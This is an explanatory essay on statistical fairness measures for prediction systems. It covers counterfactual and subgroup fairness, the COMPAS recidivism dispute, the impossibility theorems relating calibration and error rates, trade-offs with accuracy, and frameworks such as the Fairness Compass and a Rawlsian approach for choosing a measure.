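A system can meet this definition and still treat people badly if its diagram is wrong. For example, if the builder forgets the arrow from race to postcode, the system can base every decision on postcode and still pass. Kusner and colleagues concede that data generally cannot prove or refute the assumptions behind such counterfactuals. Any decision based only on things that race does not influence also passes, including a lottery. If those things are distributed equally across racial groups, approval rates will be equal too. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022) argues that the two measures are nearly the same.

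### Can race change while all else stays fixed?

Lily Hu, a philosopher, and Issa Kohler-Hausmann, a legal scholar and sociologist, object to the diagrams themselves. In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020), they discuss graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, where 44% of male applicants got in but only 35% of female applicants. The gap vanished when applicants were compared within departments, because women had applied more often to competitive ones. The usual diagram has arrows from sex to department, from department to admission, and directly from sex to admission. Isolating the direct arrow means imagining that an applicant's sex changes while the department stays the same.

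This assumes modularity, the assumption that one can change the mechanism behind one arrow without disturbing the others. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that sex and race don't work like this. Part of what it means to be a woman in a given society is that people regard mathematics as a subject for men. That expectation is part of the social category rather than a cause of it, much as hydrogen is part of water.

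They compare this to Catholicism. Individual Catholics may reject the Pope's infallibility or skip Mass. But a question about the effects of a Catholicism that had nothing to do with the Pope or Mass is no longer about Catholicism. In the same way, a diagram that separates sex from everything society attaches to it leaves out what makes sex discrimination a distinctive wrong.

The objection matters little for the red cars, because a preference for red is hardly part of what race is, but it matters much more for schooling, neighbourhood and wealth, which are the inputs lenders and employers use.

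Kusner and colleagues had anticipated part of this by treating "changing race" as shorthand for many smaller changes, each of which might be possible even if all of them together are not. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) responds that one must still choose which imagined worlds to compare and on what basis.

Another reply is that experiments don't need to change race. When researchers send employers identical CVs with different names, they change only a signal of race. In a well-known American study, CVs with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks. Weinberger defends such tests on these grounds in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, but accepts that what counts as a signal for race depends partly on social facts and moral judgements.

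*Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) argues that race itself can be a cause. Its analogy is a bird trained to peck at anything red. The bird pecks at a crimson object because the object is red, even though nobody can change the object from red to blue without also changing its shade. Race would likewise be a summary of more detailed facts about a person, and changing it means changing some of those facts. The researcher has to state which ones, and others can then dispute the choice.

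Leavitt (2026) argues in *Which Effect of Race?* that a researcher can measure a causal effect of race while letting other traits vary with race as they do in society, rather than holding them equal. In the postcode model described earlier, if an auditor changes an applicant's group but keeps the postcode, the score stays the same and the effect is zero. If the postcode varies as it does between the two groups, the effect is the gap of about 0.11 between their average scores. Similarly, in data from a Spanish-language campaign experiment, Leavitt found that Hispanic voters favoured Hispanic candidates when associated traits varied with ethnicity, but not when everything else was equal.

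In *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that any test of discrimination depends on a theory of what race is and a theory of fair treatment. They do not reject such tests. Mossé and colleagues and Leavitt largely accept that someone has to choose these theories, but deny that this rules out causal models. Either way, the finding that "race had no effect" is incomplete unless the auditor says what was allowed to change along with race.

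### Fair by race and by sex, unfair to Black women

All the group measures depend on which groups the auditor compares. The invented hiring tool in the discussion of New York's law had equal selection rates by sex and by group but not for combinations of the two. Kearns and colleagues give a more extreme case, a system that approves every Black man and every white woman and refuses everyone else. If the four combinations are equally large, it approves half of each race and half of each sex, so demographic parity holds for both traits even though the system refuses every Black woman. If half the people in each combination are creditworthy, equal opportunity also holds for both traits, because the system approves half of the creditworthy people of each race and each sex. Real systems can have milder versions of this problem. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026)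 cites later experiments by Kearns and others in which common methods for making models fair often passed on single traits but failed on combinations.

Checking every combination soon becomes impractical, because ten yes-or-no traits already produce 1,024 of them. Nor can a measure demand fairness for every conceivable set of people. Any system that makes mistakes is unfair to the set of people it made mistakes about. Kearns and colleagues therefore have the auditor define a family of subgroups in advance, such as all combinations of certain traits. For demographic parity, they require every subgroup *g* in the family to satisfy

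(share of the population in *g*) × |approval rate in *g* − overall approval rate| ≤ γ,

where γ is a small limit that the auditor chooses. Black women in this example are a quarter of the population and have an approval rate 50 points below the average, which gives 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. A limit of 0.01 would catch this easily. But if a system approves half of all applicants and refuses everyone in a subgroup that makes up 1% of them, the result is only 0.005, and the system passes.

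*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* gives an unweighted version that would catch such a case. However, the weighting limits the influence of chance differences in small subgroups. In a sample of 1,000 people, this subgroup has ten members. Even if each had a 50% chance of approval, their approval rate would be at least 20 points away from 50% about a third of the time.

Searching a large family of subgroups for unfair treatment is a learning problem. If an auditor can predict a system's decisions from race, sex and age clearly better than by always guessing the more common decision, her rule identifies a subgroup that the system treats differently. Kearns and colleagues proved that finding such a subgroup is equivalent to this prediction task, so no efficient method is guaranteed to find the unfair subgroup in every case. But standard learning methods often work in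 practice. The researchers used them to train a model in rounds, with one algorithm looking for the worst-treated subgroup and another adjusting the model in response. On a dataset about communities and crime, this approximately equalised false positive rates across subgroups defined by 18 protected attributes, while keeping the model useful.

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) introduced multicalibration, which applies the same idea to scores by requiring them to be calibrated within every subgroup in the family. If the family includes people in group B with steady jobs, the lender can no longer give everyone in the group a score of 0.3. The 400 with steady jobs must get 0.6 on average, and the other 600 must get 0.1. But if the lender never asked about jobs, an auditor with only the lender's records cannot separate the 400 from the rest.

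## Can a system satisfy every fairness measure at once?

The lender in the loan table makes mistakes at the same rates in both groups, but its approvals are less reliable in group B. COMPAS, a risk score used in many US courts, is about equally reliable for Black and white defendants, but its error rates differ widely between them. Soon after a public dispute over whether this made COMPAS biased, researchers proved that a system can rarely have both equal error rates and equal reliability across groups.

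### The COMPAS dispute

Northpointe, since renamed equivant, designed COMPAS to predict whether a defendant will commit a new offence within two years. Defendants receive a score from 1 to 10, where 1 to 4 is low risk, 5 to 7 is medium and 8 to 10 is high. The questionnaire has 137 questions, none of them about race. According to equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*, the risk score uses only six inputs, and most of the questions assess people's needs.

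In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica accused the software of bias against Black people. Its article *Machine Bias* reported that courts across the country use such scores to help decide who goes free, starting when they set bond amounts. The reporters had obtained the scores of everyone assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, they matched the pretrial scores to criminal records by name and date of birth. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, and treated both medium and high scores as predictions that someone would reoffend.

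| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested again | 1,901 | 966 |
| – rated medium or high | 1,369 | 505 |
| – rated low | 532 | 461 |
| Not arrested again | 1,795 | 1,488 |
| – rated medium or high | 805 | 349 |
| – rated low | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| Miss rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Precision | 63.0% | 59.1% |

Among people who were not arrested again, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a medium or high score. Among people who were arrested again, white defendants were far more likely to have a low score. When only high scores counted as positive predictions, the false positive rates were 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants, a larger gap in relative terms.

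Longer criminal records explain only part of this. Among people in ProPublica's data who were not arrested again, Chouldechova (2017) found in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that the odds of a score above 4 were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. They were still 1.72 times as high after she adjusted for age, sex, number of earlier offences and seriousness of the charge.

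Northpointe agreed with ProPublica on most of the facts but replied that it had chosen the wrong measure. A medium or high score was followed by a new arrest 63% of the time for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants, so a judge could interpret it in much the same way for both groups. Chouldechova confirmed that the scores were also roughly calibrated by race.

By Northpointe's own standard, however, the high-risk rating was less accurate for women than for men. ProPublica estimated that 61.2% of men rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 47.5% of women with the same rating. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, but Broward County did not use it.

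Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, also found an important error in the files ProPublica built to study two-year reoffending. Including too many or too few people with a new arrest would distort the base rates and precision more than the false positive and miss rates, because each of those error rates is calculated only among people with the same outcome.

More fundamentally, both sides judged COMPAS by new arrests, which are only a proxy for new offences. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If 400 of 1,000 people in each of two groups reoffend, and police catch 60% of them in one group and 40% in the other, the groups' arrest rates will be 24% and 16%. A score calibrated to arrests would then wrongly rate the first group as riskier, and nobody could detect the mistake from ProPublica's or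 Northpointe's figures.

### Why equal precision and equal error rates conflict

Chouldechova showed that a pattern like the one in Broward County is unavoidable when precision is equal and base rates differ. Take a group of *N* people with base rate *p*. The outcome is true for *pN* of them, so the number of true positives is the true positive rate times *pN*. The outcome is false for the other (1 − *p*)*N*, so the number of false positives is the false positive rate times (1 − *p*)*N*. Dividing one by the other gives

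false positives / true positives = [(1 − *p*)/*p*] × [false positive rate / true positive rate].

The left-hand side is the number of wrong positive predictions for each correct one, which is (1 − precision)/precision. Rearranging gives Chouldechova's identity:

false positive rate = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [(1 − precision)/precision] × true positive rate.

The loan table can be used to check it.

| | *p*/(1 − *p*) | (1 − precision)/precision | True positive rate | False positive rate |
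|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 600/400 | 80/480 | 0.8 | 0.20 |
| Group B | 300/700 | 140/240 | 0.8 | 0.20 |

Suppose the lender wants its approvals in group B to be as reliable as those in group A, while still approving 80% of the people who would repay. The middle term for group B must fall to 80/480, and the false positive rate becomes 300/700 × 80/480 × 0.8, or about 5.7%. The lender can then approve only 40, rather than 140, of the 700 people in group B who would not repay. Predictive parity holds, but a person who would not repay is 3.5 times as likely to get a loan in group A as in group B.

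The lender also cannot match group A's precision by changing group B's true positive rate while keeping its false positive rate at 20%. At that rate, the lender would make 140 bad loans to group B and would need 840 good ones to match group A's precision, but only 300 people in group B would repay.

In Broward County, the false positive rate was 1.91 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. By the same identity, this ratio is the product of three factors: 1.63 from the difference in base rates, 1.38 from the higher true positive rate for Black defendants, and 0.85 from the slightly higher precision of predictions for them.

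There is one exception for yes-or-no decisions. A lender that makes no bad loans has 100% precision and a false positive rate of zero in both groups, whatever their base rates. If it also approves half of the repayers in each group, it satisfies both equalised odds and predictive parity. But a refusal would still imply a different chance of repayment in each group, since 43% of the people refused in group A would have repaid, compared with 18% in group B.

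Demographic parity also conflicts with equal error rates when base rates differ. If the error rates are equal in both groups, the gap in approval rates is the difference in base rates multiplied by the difference between the true and false positive rates. For the lender, this is 0.3 × 0.6, or 18 percentage points. The gap would be zero only if people who would repay and people who wouldn't were equally likely to get a loan.

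Some pairs of measures are compatible. The lender could satisfy both demographic parity and predictive parity by approving 350 people in each group, 300 of whom repay. But it would approve every creditworthy person in group B and only half of those in group A.

### The theorem for scores

A lender might hope to avoid these conflicts by reporting scores instead of making yes-or-no predictions. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that this doesn't help. They considered three conditions:

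1. The scores are calibrated within each group.
2. People for whom the outcome is true have the same average score in each group.
3. People for whom the outcome is false have the same average score in each group.

The second and third conditions extend equalised odds to scores. According to the theorem, all three can hold together only if the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction.

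The reason is easiest to see with the loan applicants. If the scores are calibrated, they must add up to the number of people who would repay, which is 600 in group A and 300 in group B. Suppose repayers have an average score of 0.7 in both groups. In group A they account for 420 of the 600 points, which leaves 180 points for the 400 non-repayers, an average of 0.45. In group B the repayers account for 210 of the 300 points, which leaves 90 points for 700 non-repayers, an average of 0.13. In general, the average score of non-repayers is

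[*p*/(1 − *p*)] × (1 − average score of repayers).

With unequal base rates, this can be the same in both groups only if repayers score exactly 1, and non-repayers then score exactly 0.

With equal base rates, the conditions are easy to meet, but scores that meet them may not be useful. A lender can always satisfy them by giving every applicant the base rate as a score, which doesn't help it choose between applicants. The theorem also applies to scores that people assign by judgement, so replacing the software with a loan officer or a judge would not remove the conflict.

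### Do all the measures matter?

A proof that two measures conflict does not show that fairness requires both. In *Fairness in machine learning*, Long (2020) objects that talk of a "fairness tradeoff" assumes that it does, and he argues against equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness. The philosopher Brian Hedden goes further, arguing in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) that only calibration, of the usual statistical measures, might be necessary for a prediction to be fair.

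His argument relies on an example with coins. Each person receives a random coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads, then goes at random to room A or room B. An algorithm uses the label as the person's score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5, ignoring the room. Suppose the coins then land heads exactly as often as their labels imply.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 labelled 0.75, 8 labelled 0.125 | 10 labelled 0.6, 10 labelled 0.4 |
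| Base rate (heads) | 50% | 50% |
| Predicted heads | 60% | 50% |
| True positive rate | 90% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| Precision | 75% | 60% |

The scores are calibrated and the base rates are equal, but the predictions violate demographic parity, equal opportunity, equalised odds and predictive parity because the coins in room A are easier to predict. Hedden thinks that nobody in either room has a complaint, and concludes that the violated measures are not necessary for fairness. He limits this conclusion to predictions, because people can use a fair prediction to make unfair decisions. He also accepts that a violation may be evidence of unfairness, and that a calibrated algorithm could still be unfair in other ways.

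In *People are not coins*, Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022) reply that predictions about people usually differ morally from predictions about the coins. A coin's label describes that particular coin, whereas a person's risk score is based on the records of other, similar people. Viganò and colleagues argue that measures that don't matter for the coins may still matter for such predictions.

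As a partial answer, Hedden also imagines an algorithm that predicts real behaviour, such as defaulting on a loan, for people who are then randomly assigned to rooms. Its error rates can differ between the rooms even though no one was treated unfairly because of their room. Such differences are much less likely with large groups, because random sorting would give two rooms of several thousand people nearly the same mix of risks. The gaps in Broward County are too large to be due to chance, so they need an explanation. Hedden would agree that race, unlike a room number, affects people's lives and therefore the inputs to a prediction, but he would still deny that the gap itself is unfair.

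In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), Deborah Hellman defends comparing error rates, as ProPublica did. She argues that Northpointe's measure, equal precision, concerns what a judge should believe about a defendant with a given score. But fairness usually concerns how people are treated, and she thinks error rates are more relevant to that. Chouldechova shows how error rates can affect treatment with a simple model in which everyone predicted to be high-risk receives the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum. If the maximum were twelve months in jail and the minimum were no jail time, and courts used ProPublica's cut-off, Black defendants who were not arrested again would serve 5.4 months on average and white ones 2.8.

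Hellman compares the ratio of the false positive rate to the miss rate for each group, rather than simply adopting ProPublica's measure. In Broward County, this ratio was 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for white ones. COMPAS's mistakes therefore tended to be harsh for Black defendants and lenient for white ones. Hellman treats such a difference as a reason to suspect unfairness, not as unfairness in itself. The data may be biased, or the algorithm may be compounding an earlier injustice.

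Calibration affects both what decision-makers believe about people and how they treat them. Kleinberg and colleagues point out in their 2016 paper that if the same score means a different risk in each group, decision-makers have an incentive to treat people with that score differently according to their group. But whether fairness requires calibration is disputed. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* argues that we don't regard ordinary hiring as unfairly biased merely because it lacks calibration, and that algorithms should not face a different standard. If that is right, reducing a gap in false positive rates may be acceptable even if it makes the scores less well calibrated.

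### How risk is distributed within each group

In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel raise a different objection to comparing error rates. They argue that these rates depend heavily on how risk is distributed within each group, and so reveal little about whether a decision-maker applied the same standard to everyone.

Suppose a lender can sort applicants into only two types, those with a 90% chance of repaying and those with a 15% chance. It earns $200 on a repaid loan and loses $400 on a default, so it approves anyone whose chance of repaying is above two-thirds.

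| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 90% chance of repaying (approved) | 600 | 200 |
| 15% chance of repaying (refused) | 400 | 800 |
| Base rate | 60% | 30% |
| True positive rate | 90% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 15% | 2.9% |
| Precision | 90% | 90% |

The lender treats any two people alike if they have the same chance of repaying, yet both error rates differ between the groups. The differences come from people far from the threshold, but whether the lender applied the same standard depends on how it treated people close to it. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. It also affects Hellman's ratio, which is 1.5 in group A and 0.07 in group B. Precision happens to be equal in this example, but it would usually differ too with more than two types of applicant, so the objection also applies to Northpointe's measure.

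Making the error rates equal can also lead to worse decisions. Corbett-Davies and Goel estimated the risk of arrest for a violent offence in Broward County, where the base rates were 21% for Black defendants and 12% for white defendants. They assumed that the best policy was to detain anyone with a risk above 25%, which means accepting four detentions to prevent one violent crime. Equal false positive rates would then require thresholds of 17% for one group and 31% for the other. They assign the lower threshold to Black defendants but conclude that white defendants would face the stricter rule, so they must have swapped the two figures. Courts would detain white defendants whose risk was too low to justify it and release Black defendants whose risk was high. If violent crime mostly happens within communities, Black residents would suffer much of the harm from those releases.

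Making predictions worse can equalize false positive rates. Corbett-Davies and Goel began with a model that ranked Black and white defendants by risk about equally well. They then gave low-risk and high-risk Black defendants average scores, which made the two harder to tell apart. By the time the false positive rates matched, the model ranked Black defendants barely better than chance.

Changes in policing can have a similar effect. Suppose police in Broward County had arrested another 1,000 Black people for minor drug offences, all of whom had low scores and were not arrested again. The false positive rate for Black defendants would fall from 44.8% to 28.8%, although none of the 805 people with false positives would be any better off.

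These arguments show that unequal error rates do not prove discrimination. But a single threshold is fair only if the risk estimates are sound, and estimates based on arrests may not be. A given mistake must also be equally harmful whoever it affects. Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge that detaining a Black defendant might do more social harm than detaining a white one, which could justify separate thresholds.

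### How close can a system get?

The theorems concern exact equality, and a small violation of one measure may be acceptable if it allows a system to satisfy another. Suppose two groups have base rates of 40% and 45%, and a system has a true positive rate of 70% and a false positive rate of 20% in both. Equalised odds holds exactly, while precision is 70% in the first group and 74% in the second, a difference that few people would call a serious conflict.

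The conflict in Broward County was larger. If COMPAS's error rates for Black defendants had matched those for white defendants, its precision would have been 70% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants. Chouldechova calculated that giving Black defendants the same precision and false positive rate as white defendants would raise their miss rate from 28% to around 70%. She found that allowing even a small difference in precision greatly widens the range of possible error rates, and she suggests that accepting unequal precision may sometimes be the best choice.

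That range shows only what is arithmetically possible. A real model may not be accurate enough to reach a given combination of error rates in the group it predicts poorly for.

Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that the closer a system comes to meeting all three conditions, the closer it must be to perfect prediction or equal base rates. This limits how much relaxing the conditions can help. Better prediction does reduce the conflict. If repayers in the loan example scored 0.95 on average instead of 0.7, non-repayers would average 0.075 in group A and 0.021 in group B, a gap of about five percentage points instead of 32.

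Another approach is to weaken one of the conditions. Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, propose a criterion called Spanning, which every calibrated score satisfies. Unlike calibration, Spanning is compatible with equalised odds outside trivial cases, and it keeps some of calibration's useful properties. Whether these are enough depends on why one wants calibration. They may not be enough for a judge who wants a score of 7 to mean the same risk for every defendant.

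In *Equal Confusion Fairness*, Gursoy and Kakadiaris (2022) want developers to do as well as possible on all the main group measures, partly to stop them from picking the one that makes their system look best. They propose a single statistical test of whether true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives make up the same shares of each group. Failing the test is a reason to investigate further. But with enough data, a system will fail if the groups' base rates differ. Even a lender that predicted every outcome correctly would fail, because true positives would make up 60% of group A and 30% of group B.

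### What fairness costs the decision-maker

Satisfying even one fairness measure usually involves a trade-off. The lender with two types of applicant expects to make a profit of $140 on each of the 800 people with a 90% chance of repaying, or $112,000 from all of them. To achieve equal opportunity, it would have to close the gap between true positive rates of 90% and 60%.

The lender could approve more people in group B, but to reach another 90 repayers, it would have to make 600 loans to people with a 15% chance of repaying, at an expected loss of $186,000. Refusing 200 of the 600 good applicants in group A would be much cheaper. It would cost $28,000 and bring group A's true positive rate down to 60%. Refusing 100 of them would cost $14,000 and halve the gap. A lender that cares only about profit and the size of the gap will therefore turn away good applicants in group A without helping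 anyone in group B.

Wilms and Heitz (2026) study such choices in general in *Fairness vs Performance*. They look for the Pareto frontier, the set of decision rules for which any gain in fairness or performance would require a loss in the other. For a wide range of group measures, they prove that these rules consist of separate thresholds for each group, applied to people's probability of success. Some of these measures reward improving the position of the worst-off group, which refusing applicants in group A would not do.

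Some of the best rules by this standard look perverse. Depending on the measure, the frontier may include upper thresholds, which favour people with a lower chance of success over people with a higher one. For example, a lender could lower one group's precision to match another's by refusing the first group's most reliable applicants. The groups would then be more equal on this measure, but the refused applicants would have good reason to complain.

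The frontier depends on the population, the measure, and the costs and benefits of the decisions, not on the method used to build the system. An expert could therefore estimate the best possible trade-off and compare a company's system with it, which could help a court decide whether the company had a less discriminatory alternative. But some rules on the frontier may be illegal. In US hiring, for example, separate cut-offs by race or sex are illegal. Wilms and Heitz also give an example in which a training method produced group-specific thresholds without access to the protected attribute, so a ban on using the attribute directly may not prevent such rules.

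The frontier between fairness and performance is fixed only for a given set of inputs, so better information can improve both. Hellman considers greater accuracy the most promising remedy and would sometimes let an algorithm use race to learn which inputs are informative for each group. For instance, housing instability might predict reoffending better for white defendants than for Black defendants.

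Suppose the lender starts collecting rent records and discovers that 100 of the 800 applicants it refused in group B have a 90% chance of repaying. The other 700 have about a 4% chance. Approving the 100 adds $14,000 to its expected profit and raises group B's true positive rate to 90%, the same as group A's, so equal opportunity now holds. Predictive parity also holds, because precision is still 90% in both groups. Equalised odds does not hold, because the false positive rate is 15% in group A and 4.3% in group B.

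## How is a fairness measure chosen for a particular system?

A system can rarely satisfy every fairness measure at once, so someone has to choose among them. *Towards the Right Kind of Fairness in AI* (Ruf and Detyniecki, 2021) presents the best-known aid, a decision tree called the Fairness Compass. Users answer questions about their system, and their answers lead to a measure.

### The Fairness Compass

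The user first checks whether a law or internal rule is meant to boost an underprivileged group. If so, the measure has to compare who gets the favourable decision, regardless of data on repayment or performance. The user then chooses between equal numbers and equal rates. If ten women and two men apply for a job, inviting two of each gives equal numbers, while inviting five women and one man gives equal rates, which is called demographic parity.

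Without such a policy, the user has to decide how to interpret any difference in base rates. The user can accept the difference as real. For example, about 99% of breast cancers occur in women, and a diagnostic system should reflect that. Or the user can attribute the difference to flawed records or past injustice, as a university might if ethnic groups differ in their admission exam results. The data cannot settle which view is right, because the two views differ on whether to trust the data. A user who takes the second view will choose demographic parity, or a version of it called conditional statistical parity, which compares groups only among people who are alike in some legitimate respect. Under conditional statistical parity, a system that estimates salaries may give one group lower figures if its members work fewer hours.

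A user who accepts the difference next considers whether ground truth exists and is reliable. A biopsy, for example, can establish whether a tumour is malignant. *Explaining How Your AI System is Fair* (2021), a companion paper by Ruf and Detyniecki, gives the example of a rapid Covid test, whose results users can compare with those of a slower, more accurate laboratory test. If the only labels are human judgements, the user should try to correct any bias in them. If that fails, the researchers advise against measures that depend on the outcome, which leaves demographic parity and its conditional version.

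If outcomes are reliable, the user chooses between precision and the true positive rate. Ruf and Detyniecki suggest precision when a positive prediction leads to something punitive, such as a fraud investigation, and the true positive rate when it brings help or an opportunity, such as a loan. Choosing precision leads to predictive parity, or to calibration if the system produces scores. If the user chooses the true positive rate for yes-or-no decisions, the measure depends on which errors matter most. It is equalised odds if both kinds are serious, as in face recognition, equal opportunity if misses matter most, and predictive equality, which means equal false positive rates, if false positives matter most. An advertiser might choose equal opportunity for a job advertisement, since showing it to unqualified people does little harm.

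### When good intentions lead to bad loans

The philosopher Stefan Buijsman (2023) objects in *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs* that a user can answer all these questions with good intentions and still choose a harmful measure. He imagines a bank that wants to widen a disadvantaged group's access to credit. The bank says yes to the policy question, prefers equal rates to equal numbers, and arrives at demographic parity, which may leave the group worse off.

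The argument relies on a model by Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*. In their simulations, a borrower's credit score rises by 75 points if she repays and falls by 150 if she defaults. If her chance of repaying is *p*, the expected change is

75*p* − 150(1 − *p*) = 225*p* − 150,

which is positive only if *p* is above two-thirds. The bank is usually stricter. On the earlier terms of a $100 profit and a $400 loss, it breaks even at 0.8. Loans to people with chances between 0.67 and 0.8 therefore help the borrowers at the bank's expense, and loans to people below 0.67 hurt both on average.

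In an invented example, a bank serves 4,000 people in group A and 1,000 in group B, which is poorer. In group A, 2,400 people have a 90% chance of repaying and 1,600 have a 50% chance.

| Chance of repaying | People in group B | Bank's expected profit per loan | Expected change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | $50 | +52.5 |
| 70% | 100 | −$50 | +7.5 |
| 50% | 800 | −$150 | −37.5 |

A bank that cares only about profit lends to everyone with a 90% chance of repaying, which is 60% of group A and 10% of group B. If it has to lend to the same share of each group, it makes the most money by lending to 60% of each, because its profits on group A outweigh its losses on group B. The table below compares the results for group B, assuming that refused applicants' scores stay the same.

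| Rule | Loans to group B | Average change in score, all of group B |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | 100 | +5.3 |
| Maximum gain for group B | 200 | +6.0 |
| Equal false positive rates | 323 | +1.4 |
| Demographic parity | 600 | −9.0 |

Liu and colleagues found a similar effect when they simulated lending with 301,536 real credit scores from 2003. Demographic parity lowered the average score of Black people if a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned. It did not if a default cost ten times what a repaid loan earned, because the bank was then more cautious and lent to fewer people in both groups. Equal opportunity caused no decline in either simulation, but the researchers proved that it can. It can even make a bank lend less to the disadvantaged group than it would for profit alone. Fairness rules help in more cases if the bank underestimates how often the group repays,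 because some of the extra loans go to people who were already good borrowers.

The model covers only one round of lending. In the simulations of *Dynamic Modeling and Equilibria in Fair Decision Making* (2019), demographic parity harmed the advantaged group at first but eventually left both groups better off. In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) found that a fairer policy can pay for itself, because borrowers who repay come back as better customers. They used the same score changes as Liu and colleagues, plus a 50-point drop for refused applicants, and measured fairness by the rejection rate of the worse-off group. A bank that gave fairness little weight could have lowered its threshold for Black applicants from about 655 to 580, without changing the threshold for white applicants, and been better off after one round.

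This no longer worked when fairness meant closing the gap between the groups, because the bank then also turned away profitable white applicants. Valdrighi and colleagues also warn that a lender that measures only its own accuracy can appear to improve because its borrowers default, lose points and become easier to reject correctly.

Whether demographic parity helps or harms therefore depends on facts that the Compass does not cover, such as how much a default hurts the borrower. Buijsman considers the reply that the bank gave the wrong answers. If it had said that it had no policy and was most worried about false positives, its answers would have led to predictive equality, which Buijsman thinks would prevent the harm. In the example above, equal false positive rates do keep group B's scores from falling, but the group still gains less than it would without any fairness rule. Liu and colleagues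 suggest a more direct approach: choose the rule that raises the group's scores most within a limit on lost profit. In the example, that means 200 loans and costs the bank $5,000. This approach works only if the bank can predict reasonably well how a loan will affect a borrower.

### Deciding by Rawls's theory of justice

Buijsman uses the philosopher John Rawls's theory of justice to guide the answers. Rawls held that desirable positions should be open to everyone under fair equality of opportunity. Under his difference principle, other social and economic inequalities are acceptable only if they are to the greatest benefit of the worst-off.

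Buijsman derives two guidelines from this. For access to jobs and education, one should usually compare selection rates among people with the relevant qualifications, assuming that talent is equally common in every group. For other goods, one should focus on the kind of mistake that most affects the welfare of the worst-off, and give up accuracy only if doing so leaves them better off in absolute terms.

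Buijsman applies the second guideline to a study of mortgage applications. A model trained to be fairer raised the number of Black applicants approved from 4,722 to 12,494, while their average loan fell from $258,280 to $163,820. Total lending to the group rose from about $1.2 billion to $2.0 billion, but the overall false positive rate more than quadrupled. The new model is a clear success if judged by the gap in approval rates, but whether it is a success under the difference principle depends on how many of the new borrowers would default, which the study did not report.

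Buijsman concedes that such effects are hard to predict, that no measure of welfare suits every system, and that other theories of justice would give different answers. Another difficulty is that Rawls was writing about the institutions of a whole society, not one bank's lending. Buijsman replies that companies are part of society, and that a society cannot be just if only its government follows the principles of justice.

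A harder problem is that discrimination can wrong people who are not badly off. The difference principle alone does not explain why a rich woman has a complaint when a bank refuses her because of her sex. The theory can also support two different measures for the same decision. Buijsman places medical diagnosis under the difference principle but admits that one could treat health as a precondition of opportunity, which would favour equal rates. Equal rates of diagnosis would make little sense for a disease more common in one group. Still, the proposal requires the user to estimate how each mistake affects people, which is useful even to someone who rejects Rawls.

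### Pretrial detention

Suppose a court uses a risk score to help decide whom to hold in jail before trial. Ruf and Detyniecki give reoffending as an example of missing ground truth, because the offence lies in the future and the police may never discover it. Their decision tree therefore leads to equal detention rates across groups. If the court instead trusts arrest records as ground truth, the tree leads to predictive parity because detention is punitive. Northpointe used this standard to defend COMPAS.

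The false positive rate is a better main measure here than equal detention rates or predictive parity, neither of which fits well. It is the chance that a defendant who would not reoffend is jailed anyway, and wrongful detention is the worst harm the system can do to a defendant. Equal detention rates do not account for who is dangerous, yet a court has to justify each detention by the risk that the person poses. Predictive parity concerns how reliable a high score is, which is useful to a judge, but a defendant who would not reoffend has more reason to care about the false positive rate.

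Unreliable labels distort this measure too. In the earlier example of uneven policing, 400 of 1,000 people in each of two groups reoffend, and police catch 60% of them in one group but 40% in the other. If the system flags 70% of those who reoffend and 20% of those who do not, the true false positive rate is 20% in both groups. Calculated from arrests, however, the rate is 30.5% in the first group and 34.3% in the second, so the more heavily policed group appears to be treated better. The court should therefore also calculate the false positive rate for outcomes that depend less on policing, such as missed court dates, and publish detention rates, which require no labels.

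Corbett-Davies and Goel raise the strongest objection to this choice, which is that equalising the rates may mean jailing low-risk people in one group and releasing high-risk people in the other. That is a good reason not to set separate thresholds for the two groups. The court can still treat the gap as a reason to examine the model's inputs, or raise the threshold for everyone, which would reduce wrongful detention in both groups.

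### Medical screening

A hospital uses a model to select people for a follow-up cancer test. Cancer rates may differ between groups for biological reasons, a biopsy reliably shows whether someone has cancer, and being selected helps the patient. The Compass therefore points to equal opportunity as the measure, which here means finding the same share of cancers in each group. Buijsman expects missed cases to do more harm than false alarms, as long as doctors confirm the diagnosis before treatment, and so chooses the same measure.

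Detection is likely to differ between patients if some have thin medical records. *AI Fairness in Practice*, a workbook from the Alan Turing Institute (Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, 2023), describes a hypothetical model that helps doctors decide whom to discharge. Poorer patients have less contact with doctors and so have shorter records, which the model treats as a sign of lower risk. It is therefore more likely to recommend discharging them too soon.

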